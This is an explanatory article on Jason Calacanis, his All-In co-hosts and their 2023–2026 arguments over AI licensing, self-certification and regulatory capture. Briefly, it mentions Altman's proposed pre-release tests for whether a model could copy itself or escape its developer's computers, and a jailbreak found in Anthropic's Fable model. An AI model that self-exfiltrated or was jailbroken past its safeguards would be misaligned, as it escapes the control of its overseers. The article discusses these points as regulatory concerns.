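# Jason Calacanis on AI Regulation, Regulatory Capture and His Disagreements with David Sacks

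## Calacanis, his co-hosts and the rules they argue about

Jason Calacanis is an American technology investor and the moderator of *All-In*, a weekly podcast on business, technology and politics. He hosts it with three other investors: David Sacks, Chamath Palihapitiya and David Friedberg. Since 2023 the four have argued on the show about whether and how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. Much of the argument is about regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests instead of the public's. The argument became important beyond the show's audience in December 2024, when Donald Trump picked Sacks as his "AI and crypto czar", the informal title of the White House special adviser on those two industries. In that role, Sacks helped write the AI rules that he and Calacanis disagreed about.

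### The four hosts

Calacanis makes his living from startups. SALT's *Jason Calacanis*, a speaker page for an investment conference, lists him as founder and chief executive of LAUNCH. The company has run an incubator for founders and, according to Fordham University, a yearly startup festival that draws thousands. All-In Podcast's *Jason Calacanis* credits him with more than 350 early-stage investments, including Uber and Robinhood, while the website of This Week in Startups, his other long-running show, puts the count above 400. He is also All-In's executive producer, and The Wall Street Journal's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Podcast Is Now Hot in Washington Too* calls him the "moderator and leader" of the group.

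Sacks was an early executive at the payments company PayPal, alongside Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. The New York Times reported in *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) that he then built Yammer, a workplace messaging company that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion, and started the venture firm Craft Ventures in 2017. Palihapitiya is a former Facebook executive turned investor. Basu describes him as a prominent Trump booster in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (2026). Friedberg, also a venture capitalist, sits on the president's science council.

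### Sacks in government

Trump announced the appointment on 5 December 2024. Sacks would guide policy on AI and cryptocurrency. Fortune (2024) reported that he would also lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts. A January 2025 White House *Fact Sheet* (2025) made whoever held the czar's post a co-chair of that council.

Sacks served as a "special government employee", an unpaid status that let him keep working at Craft. Federal rules limit such employees to 130 days of work in any twelve months. Because only days worked count, Sacks could stretch the job over more than a year. In September 2025 Senator Warren's office (2025) wrote to ask how many days he had used. On 26 March 2026 he told Bloomberg Television that his time was up, Nandita Bose reported for Reuters. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports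 that an administration official confirmed his departure.

He kept an advisory role. The day before, the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) had listed him, now by name, as co-chair of PCAST with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Friedberg was among the thirteen members, along with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, noted that nearly all the members were current or former chief executives of large technology companies.

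Sacks also kept direct access to Trump. In the spring of 2026 the White House considered a 90-day government review of frontier models, the most capable AI models, before their release. Basu writes that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected to the delay. Palihapitiya was mentioned as a candidate for the czar's post in September 2026, but on 4 October, as Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, Trump gave it to Clayton. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Clayton leads a new White House "Super Intelligence Force" with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

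The podcast's closest involvement with the administration's AI policy came on 23 July 2025, when All-In co-hosted the launch of the AI Action Plan in Washington with Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and tech investors. Sacks had produced the 28-page plan with Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser and former venture capitalist. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*, describes a live podcast with flags and patriotic music, at which Sacks and his co-hosts walked through the plan and interviewed guests including Vice President JD Vance and Huang. The plan's more than 90 recommendations included looser federal and state rules on AI development, more data centres, and exports of American technology to approved countries. Friedberg told the audience that AI was "not destroying jobs". Trump gave the keynote speech and signed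 executive orders to speed up data centre construction and AI exports.

### What each host stands to gain

Calacanis invests in small startups, which gives him a financial reason to oppose rules that apply to small developers. A company with a handful of employees has no legal department, and the money it spends on compliance can't go toward its product. It's less obvious that he has a financial reason to oppose rules that apply only to the largest AI laboratories. Strict testing of a few frontier models would cost most of his companies nothing directly, though it might delay the models they build on or raise their price.

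He presumably also gains from All-In itself, which has benefited from its Washington connections. The Times estimated ticket sales for its 2025 conference at about $21 million, up from $15 million the year before, and cabinet secretaries appeared as guests. So Calacanis had some commercial reason to stay on good terms with Sacks while arguing with him. He does not seem to have kept quiet about the president, though. Basu calls him the show's "political outlier" and says he often criticises Trump over Iran and inflation. Basu reports no comparable split over AI.

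Palihapitiya and Friedberg also have investments in technology, and both have political standing to protect, Friedberg through his council seat and Palihapitiya through his support for Trump. Sacks has the largest interest of the four. Basu reports that he has also given his blessing to a midterm election operation of more than $100 million that backs Trump's AI agenda and works against candidates who want tougher regulation.

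Critics accuse Sacks of making policy for industries he was invested in. The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he held directly or through Craft, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It also reported that All-In had asked sponsors for $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events at the July summit. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then stepped in so that the podcast would not be the sole host. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, said in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) that the White House had given him "sham ethics waivers". Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, told the same reporter that Sacks's judgment worried him more than the conflicts did. Mike Masnick, of the technology blog Techdirt, argued more broadly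 in June 2026 that the venture capitalists who backed Trump in the name of protecting AI had wanted access and power all along.

Sacks has answered several times. "It's actually cost me a lot of money to serve," he said on All-In, adding that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of holdings. Axios (2025) had earlier reported a White House memo on his sale of stakes in xAI and Meta. His spokeswoman called the conflict-of-interest story false and said that All-In lost money on the July event and that the reception never took place. In a letter described in TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*, his lawyers added that he had given up any podcast revenue tied to AI or crypto companies. The podcast's chief executive did not reply to the Times.

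The two sides are partly counting different things. The White House said Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, over 99 percent of his holdings in companies that might raise a concern. In its waivers, it classed 438 of the 449 remaining companies as ordinary software or hardware makers. The Times counted them as AI companies because they advertise AI products or have AI in their names. Most software firms now do some of that, so the count of 449 reflects how widely Sacks was exposed to AI policy but is a poor guide to how much he could make from it. The public filings don't give the value of what he kept or the dates of his sales, and the Times itself concluded that it was hard to tell whether he had profited. The record does show that he kept a wide stake in the industry while he made policy for it.

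### Regulatory capture

Suppose a new rule requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to spend $5 million a year on audits and paperwork. A firm with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.05 percent of it, which it could easily absorb. A startup with $2 million in revenue would owe two and a half times its revenue, so it would close or never open. If the rule shut ten such startups and their customers moved to the large firm, that firm would gain $20 million in sales for the $5 million it spent. It would therefore have a reason to lobby for the rule even if the audits made nobody safer.

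The economist George Stigler described this pattern in 1971, and it is what most people in the AI debate mean by capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses a wider definition, under which the policy must go against the public interest and result from industry influence on policymakers. The large firm's gain in the example therefore does not prove capture. If the audits prevented serious accidents, that benefit could outweigh the lost competition. Legislators could also remove much of the problem by exempting firms below a certain revenue.

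The wider definition also covers companies that lobby for weak rules or none. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts. Most of the experts feared weak regulation more than excessive regulation, and most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. In 15 interviews, they named agenda-setting, or influence over which questions policymakers take up, as a channel for industry influence. They named the media in seven interviews and the social status of industry figures in seven. A podcast whose hosts interview cabinet members and help to present a president's AI plan could plausibly exert influence through all three channels.

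This makes capture an awkward accusation for anyone on All-In to make. The hosts accused OpenAI of it after its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the Senate in 2023, and critics of Sacks can make a similar case against him as an investor who helped loosen the rules for his own industry. Wei and colleagues, who cite a 2023 All-In episode as an example of public talk about capture, question the sincerity of some companies and investors who make the charge when it suits them. An accuser with a stake in the outcome can still be right. Both accusations depend on who influenced the rule and whether the public ended up worse off.

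### From liability to licensing

When the hosts argue over "regulation" they are often comparing quite different arrangements. From lightest to heaviest, these are the main ones:

1. Liability after harm. Nobody checks a model in advance. If it injures someone, the victim can sue, and the fear of damages is supposed to make developers careful. A startup pays little until something goes wrong, at which point a single judgment can finish it.
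2. Self-certification. AI companies test their own models against standards the industry has agreed, and release them without government sign-off.
3. A self-regulatory organisation, or SRO. The industry funds a body that sets and enforces its rules under government oversight, as FINRA does for American stockbrokers. A 2026 proposal would create one for AI.
4. Pre-release approval. A developer may not release a model until a government body has passed it. People call this an "FDA for AI" or an "FAA for AI", after the American regulators of drugs and aviation. Much of the cost is delay, which was Sacks's objection to the 90-day review.
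5. Licensing. The government approves the company as well as the product. Without a licence a firm may not build or offer certain models, and the regulator can take the licence away.

This order is approximate. A licence that any applicant can get by filling in a form would burden a startup less than a strict SRO with high membership fees, and an SRO run by the biggest laboratories could shut out rivals as effectively as a government agency could. Sacks is near the light end. In September 2026 he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fears of harm from AI were turning into "a panic". The All-In Podcast has covered most of the range. Its summary of an episode from early October 2026 lists audits, enforcement, the regulation of computing power, and whether governance should be "industry-led or globally centralized".

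Another question is which government makes the rule. A US state may regulate AI unless a valid federal law conflicts with the state's law or reserves the subject to the federal government. In either case, federal law overrides the state's, which lawyers call preemption. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the December 2025 order that Sacks helped shape told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

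### How far a podcast remark can show a settled view

Calacanis has made most of his comments about AI rules while moderating the show. A moderator has to keep four people talking, and an easy way to do that is to raise a position Sacks will want to rebut. When Calacanis asks whether somebody ought to test a model before its release, he may be giving his opinion or just prompting Sacks. A single remark of that kind is weak evidence of his views. It is stronger evidence if he returns to it months later or maintains it after the others push back. A detailed proposal, specifying who would do the testing and what would happen to a model that failed, is stronger still.

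It can also be hard to tell who is speaking. The machine transcript of All-In Podcast's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, an episode that dealt with state AI laws, labels its speakers by number and misspells Friedberg as "Freeberg". Calacanis gives his own name in the opening, but after that a reader has to infer who is speaking from the exchange, for instance from the name the next speaker uses in reply. Press accounts often treat the four hosts as a bloc. Basu writes that "the hosts" spent much of a September 2026 episode portraying warnings about AI as an organised "doomer" campaign, without saying which of them said what.

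Sacks's views are easier to establish because readers can compare his comments on the podcast with the Action Plan he helped draft and the executive order he helped shape. Calacanis has held no such government post, so most of the evidence for his views is what he has said.

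## Sam Altman's 2023 testimony and the charge of regulatory capture

The hosts were already arguing about an approval agency for AI a month before Altman testified before the Senate. On 14 April 2023, in episode 124, they spent about 35 minutes on a chapter titled "How to regulate AI?" in the episode notes (All-In, 2023). Palihapitiya had prompted the discussion with a tweet that drew more than 1.2 million views. He wrote that AI would need an oversight body like the FDA, which must approve new drugs, or the FAA, which must approve new modes of air travel.

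### The debate of April 2023

Palihapitiya used to run Facebook's platform for outside developers, where the company ran submitted code in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), watched what it did and decided whether to release it. He wanted a new agency, staffed by people with doctorates in the field, to do the same with AI models. The companies that rent out computing power would have to enforce its decisions. He thought a review might take weeks and accepted that this would hurt some small developers, because he considered the worst outcomes bad enough that it was "worth slowing some folks down". He expected that without a new agency, regulators and courts would apply old laws that didn't fit the technology.

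Sacks replied that it was too early. Everyone agrees that the test for a drug is a double-blind trial, he said, but nobody had an equivalent for AI. He therefore expected approval to depend on political connections. Big donors would get their projects approved, while a student working in a dorm room wouldn't know how to begin. Sacks made this argument, which is most of the case for regulatory capture, before Altman had proposed anything to Congress.

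Friedberg wanted the law to punish hacking and fraud without regulating the tools. He said a model like GPT-4 would fit on a hard drive, so a developer who couldn't get US approval could run it on servers abroad. He thought the government could stop that only by monitoring the open internet.

All-In Podcast Summary's *AutoGPT's massive potential and risk, AI regulation, Bob Lee/SF update* (2023) gives the positions of these three but none for Calacanis. He did have one, but it is hard to find because the transcript doesn't name the speakers. One host compared AI models to cars, saying that you can build a car without brakes and drive it on your own land in Napa, but it has to meet safety standards before you take it on a public road. Palihapitiya later credited that point to "Jason". Calacanis had offered it as a "steel man", the strongest version he could make of Palihapitiya's case, so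 it doesn't show that he agreed.

When Sacks asked how any reviewer could judge a program that was harmless in 99.9 percent of cases, Calacanis said an industry could either regulate itself, as film studios had by rating their own films, or answer to an outside government body, as with drugs and cars. "I think now is the time for self regulation," he said, to avoid the "massive heavy hand of government". These remarks are attributed to Calacanis by elimination. The speaker is arguing with Sacks and mentions an example that he and Palihapitiya had just come up with, which leaves only Calacanis or Friedberg, and Friedberg was arguing that the danger was overblown.

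Calacanis disagreed. He described someone telling an AI agent to look for weaknesses in the electrical grid and keep attacking until it succeeded. He also thought criminals could use agents to mass-produce fake bank websites, test which emails fooled people and increase the rate of fraud perhaps tenfold. Sacks objected that he was assuming capabilities that didn't exist yet. Calacanis largely agreed with Palihapitiya about the danger but with Sacks about the remedy. He and Sacks bickered over who had brought up self-regulation first. Sacks had the better claim to the idea, since he had already pointed to the safety teams inside companies like OpenAI, but Calacanis seems to have been the first to use the word.

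Although some people know Calacanis as the host who wants AI companies to be accountable, in April 2023 he was less open to oversight than Palihapitiya. Palihapitiya wanted a federal agency with the power to block a release, while Calacanis wanted the industry to regulate itself first so that no such agency would be necessary. He returned to self-regulation after both sides had argued against it, so he was doing more than prompting discussion as a moderator.

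### What Altman asked for

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, together with Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI methods, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what two or three reforms they would make if they were in charge for a day. Altman gave this answer:

1. A new agency would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", and could take the licence away.
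2. The government would set safety standards built around dangerous capabilities. A model would have to pass specific tests before its release, for instance a test of whether it could copy itself or escape from its developer's computers.
3. Independent auditors would check the companies.

Altman added that he wanted licences for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability, and not for the models of the day. Marcus, one of the field's best-known sceptics, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any wide deployment, so their positions on this point were fairly close.

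One exchange at the hearing lends some support to the capture argument. Kennedy asked whether there were people qualified to administer such rules, and Altman said that OpenAI would be happy to send recommendations. Very few people in 2023 knew how to test a frontier model, and most of them worked for the companies that would need the licences. An agency would have had to hire from those companies or take their advice, even if Altman's offer was only a courtesy.

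The hosts discussed the hearing three days later. "Sam just went straight for the end game here, which is regulatory capture," Sacks said, as quoted in All-In Podcast Summary's *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators, AI's "nuclear" potential, big pharma bundling* (2023). Palihapitiya still favoured thoughtful oversight. Friedberg repeated his practical objection that regulators would have no good way to approve models once they ran on people's own devices and changed every day, which he expected to happen within five or ten years.

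The phrase "playing chess with regulators", a view of Altman often credited to Calacanis, appears in the episode's title and in a chapter heading in the notes that All-In (2023) published. Neither attributes it to a speaker, and a producer could have written it to sum up Sacks's argument. All-In Predictions' *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators, AI's "nuclear" potential, big pharma bundling* (2025) does credit Calacanis with a remark from the episode, but that remark is about ChatGPT's new phone app, which he expected to increase the number of users tenfold.

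### From Gurley's talk to Biden's order

That September, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley gave a talk on regulatory capture at the podcast's own conference. He drew on Stigler's theory and on cases he had seen as an investor. In one, cities began building cheap public Wi-Fi networks, and telephone companies lobbied for state laws to stop them. In another, the 2009 stimulus law paid doctors to adopt electronic health records while the head of Epic, a leading seller of those records, sat on a federal committee that advised on the rules. Gurley ended by crediting Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington, which he put at 2,851 miles.

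The cases show that capture happens in industries people don't think of as corrupt, and can happen under a rule with a respectable purpose. But Gurley, an investor, was looking for rules that had gone wrong, so his cases don't show how often a safety rule leads to capture.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the first large federal step on frontier models, and it did much less than Altman had proposed. It required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much computing at the time. The order created no licence, and a company could release its model whatever the tests found. It also asked the Commerce Department to study models whose weights anyone can download, but did not restrict them. Trump revoked the order on his first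 day back in office, in January 2025.

### Calacanis puts the charge to Altman

Altman came on the show himself in May 2024, for All-In's *In conversation with Sam Altman*. He told the hosts that frontier systems might become capable of "significant global harm" in the not very distant future, and that he'd like an international agency to make sure the most powerful ones had reasonable safety testing. The questioner then put the capture charge to him directly, mentioning Gurley's talk and saying that OpenAI had the resources to lobby and get close to politicians, while the startups the questioner cared about and invested in did not. The transcript doesn't name speakers here either, but the questioner is almost certainly Calacanis, because the same speaker then calls on Sacks and Palihapitiya for their questions, which is the moderator's job.

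Altman answered that he would be "fine" with a rule that applied only to models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion or $100 billion, and that he didn't think such a rule would burden startups at all. Calacanis compared this with nuclear inspections, where inspectors need to watch only the few people who hold the raw material. He called the idea interesting and moved on.

It's a good answer to the question as Calacanis asked it, because none of the early-stage companies he backs would come near a $10 billion computer. But the line was so high that it would have exempted OpenAI too. Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, about a hundredth of $10 billion. A threshold also does less for a growing company that crosses the line just as it becomes a serious rival to the leaders. It would then have to apply for its first licence while competing with companies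 that had been through the process several times. How much this matters depends on what the tests cost compared with the training. If testing adds one percent to a $10 billion project, it won't stop anyone who can raise the $10 billion, but a year's delay might.

Another host, probably Friedberg, complained that proposed laws in California and Washington would let officials audit a company's code and the inner workings of its models. Altman agreed that this was a bad idea. He preferred something like aircraft certification, in which inspectors test what the machine does. He wanted an agency to set the tests, because he thought any details legislators wrote into law would be wrong within twelve months. That flexibility is useful, but it also gives an agency the kind of discretion that Sacks had said would favour the well connected.

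### Sacks's case against Anthropic

By 2025 Sacks was in the White House, and his main target had changed from OpenAI to Anthropic, the developer of Claude. On 14 October he wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that he was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that startups were among its most important customers and that it had no reason to harm them.

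Sacks made a more careful version of the argument on the episode of 27 March 2026, just after he left his post as czar. He said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime", in which companies would have to go to Washington before they released a model or sold advanced chips abroad. MRC Free Speech America (2026) quotes him as conceding that the company might be acting for ideological reasons and not to shut out competitors. He called it regulatory capture "regardless", because the rules would create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome".

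This concession strengthens Sacks's argument in one way, because he no longer has to prove what Amodei privately wants, which nobody outside the company can do. But it also makes "capture" much less of an accusation. If any rule that makes entry harder counts as capture, then so do aircraft certification and the requirement that surgeons go to medical school. Sacks would still need to show that the public ends up worse off. He has mostly argued that the dangers are exaggerated, so his case depends mostly on that claim. If he's right, a licensing scheme would do more harm than good even if every AI company supported it in good faith.

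In May 2026 he turned the argument into a parable on the show, about John D. Rockefeller selling "Safe Oil". Presumably he meant that a monopolist who can get the government to treat his product as the safe one doesn't have to beat his rivals on price. The history of the oil business fits his argument less well, because badly refined kerosene did explode in people's lamps in the nineteenth century, and states passed inspection laws in response. Rockefeller's company took the name Standard Oil partly to suggest consistent quality. Inspection probably did suit large refiners better than small ones, but it also addressed a real danger. The case for breaking up Standard Oil rested on its treatment of competitors and didn't require anyone to deny that bad kerosene exploded.

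Sacks's argument covers only the kind of failure in which an agency requires too much, but an approval agency for AI could also fail by requiring too little of the dominant company. The FAA did this with Boeing when it let the company's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which many critics describe as capture. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

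### Altman's reversal

If Altman's plan in 2023 was to win a protected position through licences, he did not stick to it. On 8 May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful models. Zvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, called this the "final form" of Altman's turn towards opposing all meaningful regulation, and quoted the analyst Peter Wildeford comparing it with Altman's request for a licensing agency two years earlier.

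Altman's reversal has several possible explanations. He may have meant what he said in 2023 and later changed his mind. He may have wanted licensing to protect OpenAI from competitors and given up when an administration hostile to it took office. Or he may have told each set of senators roughly what they wanted to hear, in which case neither testimony reveals much about his strategy. The timing somewhat weakens the capture theory. OpenAI had more to fear from competitors in 2025 than in 2023, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had by then released a strong model that anyone could download. Licensing would have been more useful to OpenAI in 2025, when Altman opposed it, than in 2023, when he supported it.

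He has since changed his position again, at least partly. In August 2026, he and Amodei both supported a self-regulatory organisation for AI modelled on FINRA, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026). Sacks said on the show that it would work as a government agency with pre-release approval and protect the incumbents.

Congress never enacted the 2023 licensing plan, so Altman can only be accused of attempting regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts about how companies influence policy. Besides agenda-setting, the experts named advocacy in 13 of the 17 interviews, "academic capture" (in which company money shapes research) in 10, and information management in 9. These are the impressions of a small group, and they don't measure whether any law changed as a result. Still, most of the group feared weak regulation,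 and Altman's 2025 testimony is closer to that than his 2023 testimony.

Anthropic is a harder case for the sceptics. It kept asking for regulation after the White House had turned against the idea and the president's adviser was attacking the company by name. A company that only wanted government favours might have chosen an easier way to get them. That is some evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't answer Sacks's point about the effects.

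### Open-source models

Calacanis took the charge of regulatory capture seriously enough to ask Altman about it, although he introduced it as "the criticism" and did not challenge Altman's answer. His stake in the matter is clearest with open-source models. A startup that downloads one pays only for the computers to run it, and no supplier can cut off its access. If it builds on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models instead, it pays for every use and depends on a supplier that may become its competitor.

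Altman's 2023 plan would have been hard to apply to open models, even with a high threshold. His agency could "take that license away", which works if the developer runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, revoking the developer's licence doesn't remove their copies. A cautious agency would therefore have to be stricter with open models before release, or refuse them altogether. There is a real safety argument for this, since a dangerous model is worse if it can't be recalled, but it would also benefit the companies that sell closed models.

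In the 2024 interview, one of the hosts pressed Altman on this history. The host said that OpenAI had first said AI was too important for one company to own, then decided it was too dangerous to share, which a cynic would call "a capitalistic move". Altman didn't really answer the part about danger. He said that OpenAI had given people a free version of ChatGPT, that it would open-source more in future, and that he wanted a good open model that could run on his phone.

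The dispute sharpened in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-source model, led to a debate about banning such models in the United States. A ban would take a cheap alternative away from American startups and send some of them back to OpenAI and Anthropic as customers. Its supporters could answer that dependence on Chinese software is a security risk regardless of who profits from a ban. On the 31 July show, the hosts discussed China's progress in open-source AI and "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in which Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. All-In's *Chip Stocks Crash, $20B Fund Margin Called, Frontier Labs* (2026) describes a debate among the hosts over whether the letter came from sincere concern or a capture strategy, but does not say which side Calacanis took. A slowdown that bound everyone would tend to keep the leading companies ahead, so even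 a sincere letter would have served its signatories. If Chinese developers ignored the slowdown and kept giving their models away, it would hurt the signatories instead, unless the government also kept those models out.

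## Who should test AI models before release

By mid-2026 Calacanis had decided that the way to avoid regulatory capture was for AI companies to run their own models through tests the industry had agreed on, and then release them without asking the government. He had favoured self-regulation since 2023, but he gave details, and only a few, when the federal government began to intervene over Anthropic's most powerful models.

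### "FDA for AI"

In the spring of 2026, officials were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that Dario Amodei had described as a cybersecurity weapon, according to Shortform's *World's First Trillionaire, Anthropic Fable Banned, The New Oligarchs, Iran Peace Deal* (2026). Talk of a federal approval agency followed, and the hosts discussed it in a May episode whose full title, as given in StationLM's *Elon's Anthropic Deal, The Next AI Monopoly?*, includes "'FDA for AI' Panic".

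Calacanis rejected the agency, but he also told Palihapitiya that AI shouldn't be "a total free-for-all". Palihapitiya had wanted such an agency in 2023, but he now seems to favor less regulation than Calacanis does.

The hosts also discussed identity checks and usage logs. An AI company would verify its customers' identities, as a bank does, and record what they ask its models to do, so that investigators could trace a cyberattack to whoever planned it. That might catch some criminals, but it wouldn't help with models that people download and run themselves, and the logs would create a privacy risk. StationLM's *Can the AI Industry Regulate Itself?* (2026) recounts the hosts' July discussion of Grok Build, an xAI coding tool that had uploaded users' entire codebases to SpaceX's servers without their consent. In June the hosts had also worried that Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which already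 have systems for verifying customers, could become permanent gatekeepers and charge everyone else for access.

One host, possibly Calacanis, claimed in May that fear of lawsuits already made AI companies careful. The claim is partly right, but it depends on victims being able to prove their case. Suppose a new model has a one percent chance of being used in an attack that causes $10 billion in damage, and an extra month of testing would find the flaw but cost $60 million in lost sales. The expected damage is $100 million, so a company that was sure to pay for all of it would do the testing. If victims could prove where the attack came from only half the time, the company would expect to pay $50 million, which is less than the testing would cost. A small startup might skip the testing anyway, because it would go bankrupt long before paying $10 billion.

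The White House settled for something milder than an FDA-style system. The Information's *Microsoft’s Homegrown AI Models, Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026) describes a "30-day model-sharing compromise" in the order Trump had issued by early June. Officials had considered 90 days.

### Calacanis's alternative

Later that month the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and on Fable, a version of the same model built for wider commercial release (Fortune, 2026). Sacks gave his account on the 19 June show. Amazon, a major Anthropic shareholder, had found a jailbreak in Fable (a way round the model's safeguards) and reported it to the administration. Amodei thought the risk was minor and resisted taking the model down, even after the Treasury Secretary phoned him. Anthropic had no way to give access only to users in the United States, so when a formal export-control letter arrived,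 it shut off access for everyone.

This was probably the episode in which Calacanis made his proposal. He replayed a clip of it in mid-July without giving a date, but Shortform describes the hosts on 19 June calling for a coalition of AI developers that would set testing standards and certify models, much as the video game industry rates games. In the clip, the scheme has three steps:

1. The big companies agree on a set of tests. Calacanis named Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk.
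2. Each company runs the tests and certifies its own models.
3. The company releases the model. The government doesn't approve it, because in his view the government "doesn't understand the models".

He said that companies should certify their models and could then release them "without the government getting involved", so he evidently meant certification to replace official approval. He had first said that they should certify models "before asking the government" to do so, which on its own could mean that official approval would come afterwards.

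There is a reasonable case for this. The companies know their models better than anyone else and can change a test as soon as it goes out of date. A startup could run a published set of tests itself, perhaps in days, instead of paying its staff for months while it waits in a queue.

Calacanis called self-certification "the simplest thing in the world to do", but he didn't say what would happen to a model that failed, or who would check that a company had tested it properly. Both questions came up in the Fable case. Anthropic had looked at the jailbreak and judged it minor, Amazon and the White House disagreed, and under self-certification Anthropic's judgment would presumably have stood. It's also odd for a startup investor to have three of the largest companies in the world choose the tests. They could choose ones that are cheap for them and expensive for everybody else, which is the kind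 of capture he had asked Altman about.

### What film and game ratings support

Calacanis used film ratings as an example in 2023 and again in the clip, where he added video games. Hollywood introduced its ratings in 1968, and the games industry followed in 1994 after Senate hearings on violent games. The history supports him on one point, because both industries kept the government from rating their products and both systems have lasted for decades.

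Film studios leave ratings to their trade association, which runs a board of parents who watch each film and decide. The games industry has a similar body, the Entertainment Software Rating Board, but for many downloadable games the developer fills in a questionnaire and software assigns the rating. That questionnaire is the closest match to what Calacanis has in mind.

A film rating also has a different purpose from a safety test, because it helps parents decide what their children can watch. If a model can break into a hospital's computers, the people in danger are the patients, who aren't the model's customers and would have no reason to look up its rating. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking might appeal most to hackers. A safety test therefore has to be able to stop a release, which a rating usually can't do.

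Ratings sometimes keep a product off the market. The main console makers won't carry games rated "Adults Only", so publishers cut material to get a milder rating. Cloud companies could similarly refuse to host uncertified models, which would make Calacanis's scheme much stronger. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon run the largest clouds and also develop models, so they would be deciding whether their competitors could go on sale.

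ProMarket has published a proposal for AI ratings that stays closer to what ratings do well. Developers could volunteer their models for a third party to evaluate against transparent criteria. Models that passed would get a certificate to help consumers, such as parents, find reliable products, and their developers would face less risk of liability. The evaluator might be a group of independent experts, or an industry coalition like the council that sets security standards for payment cards. The card council may be a better precedent for Calacanis than Hollywood, because its rules are private but the card networks can penalize shops that ignore them.

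### Hassabis's plan and Sacks's five conditions

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US-led "Frontier AI Standards Body" (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, in *Lawfare Daily*). He modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. Industry would pay for the body, independent technical experts would run it, and the federal government would oversee it. Developers would submit frontier models 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a requirement. The experts would look for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and national security, and update their benchmarks every quarter. They could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development if they thought it was needed.

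A week later, Kahn (2026) wrote in *A FINRA for AI?* that the plan was gaining momentum. Calacanis listed Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Jack Clark among those who had responded well to it. He then played his old clip and asked his co-hosts to congratulate him for "nailing it again". Palihapitiya said he had liked the plan until he learned that Calacanis might have had the same idea.

Hassabis wanted outsiders to examine the models, the government to oversee the examiners, and the law eventually to require examination. Calacanis had proposed none of these. He may have considered the differences minor, or may just have enjoyed claiming the credit, but his approval suggests that he could accept more supervision than his own scheme provided.

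Friedberg made the best argument for the plan. He said the AI rules California had tried to pass no longer fitted the technology a year later, whereas a self-regulatory body could change its tests as models changed. He described FINRA as ultimately answering to committees of Congress, but that leaves out the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules. Most firms that trade securities for the public also have to join FINRA, so an AI body that copied it closely would involve quite a lot of government.

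Sacks said that it might surprise people, but he could "potentially get on board", speaking only for himself. He thought a self-regulatory body would be "infinitely better" than a new agency, which he expected to become a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. A month's delay would turn into many months, and the United States would lose the AI race. He had given Hassabis five conditions:

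1. Broad membership. The body must include startups and open-source developers, so that the three biggest labs can't control it.
2. Frontier models only. It should review a model only if it is more capable than anything already available.
3. Catastrophic risks only. For Sacks these are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He didn't want a "speech regulator" that dealt with disinformation.
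4. Voluntary first. The body should prove that it works before the law makes it mandatory.
5. A substitute for a new agency. If the government created both, he saw no reason to support the body.

He added that it must not restrict open source. Hassabis had told him privately that the conditions were good ideas, he said.

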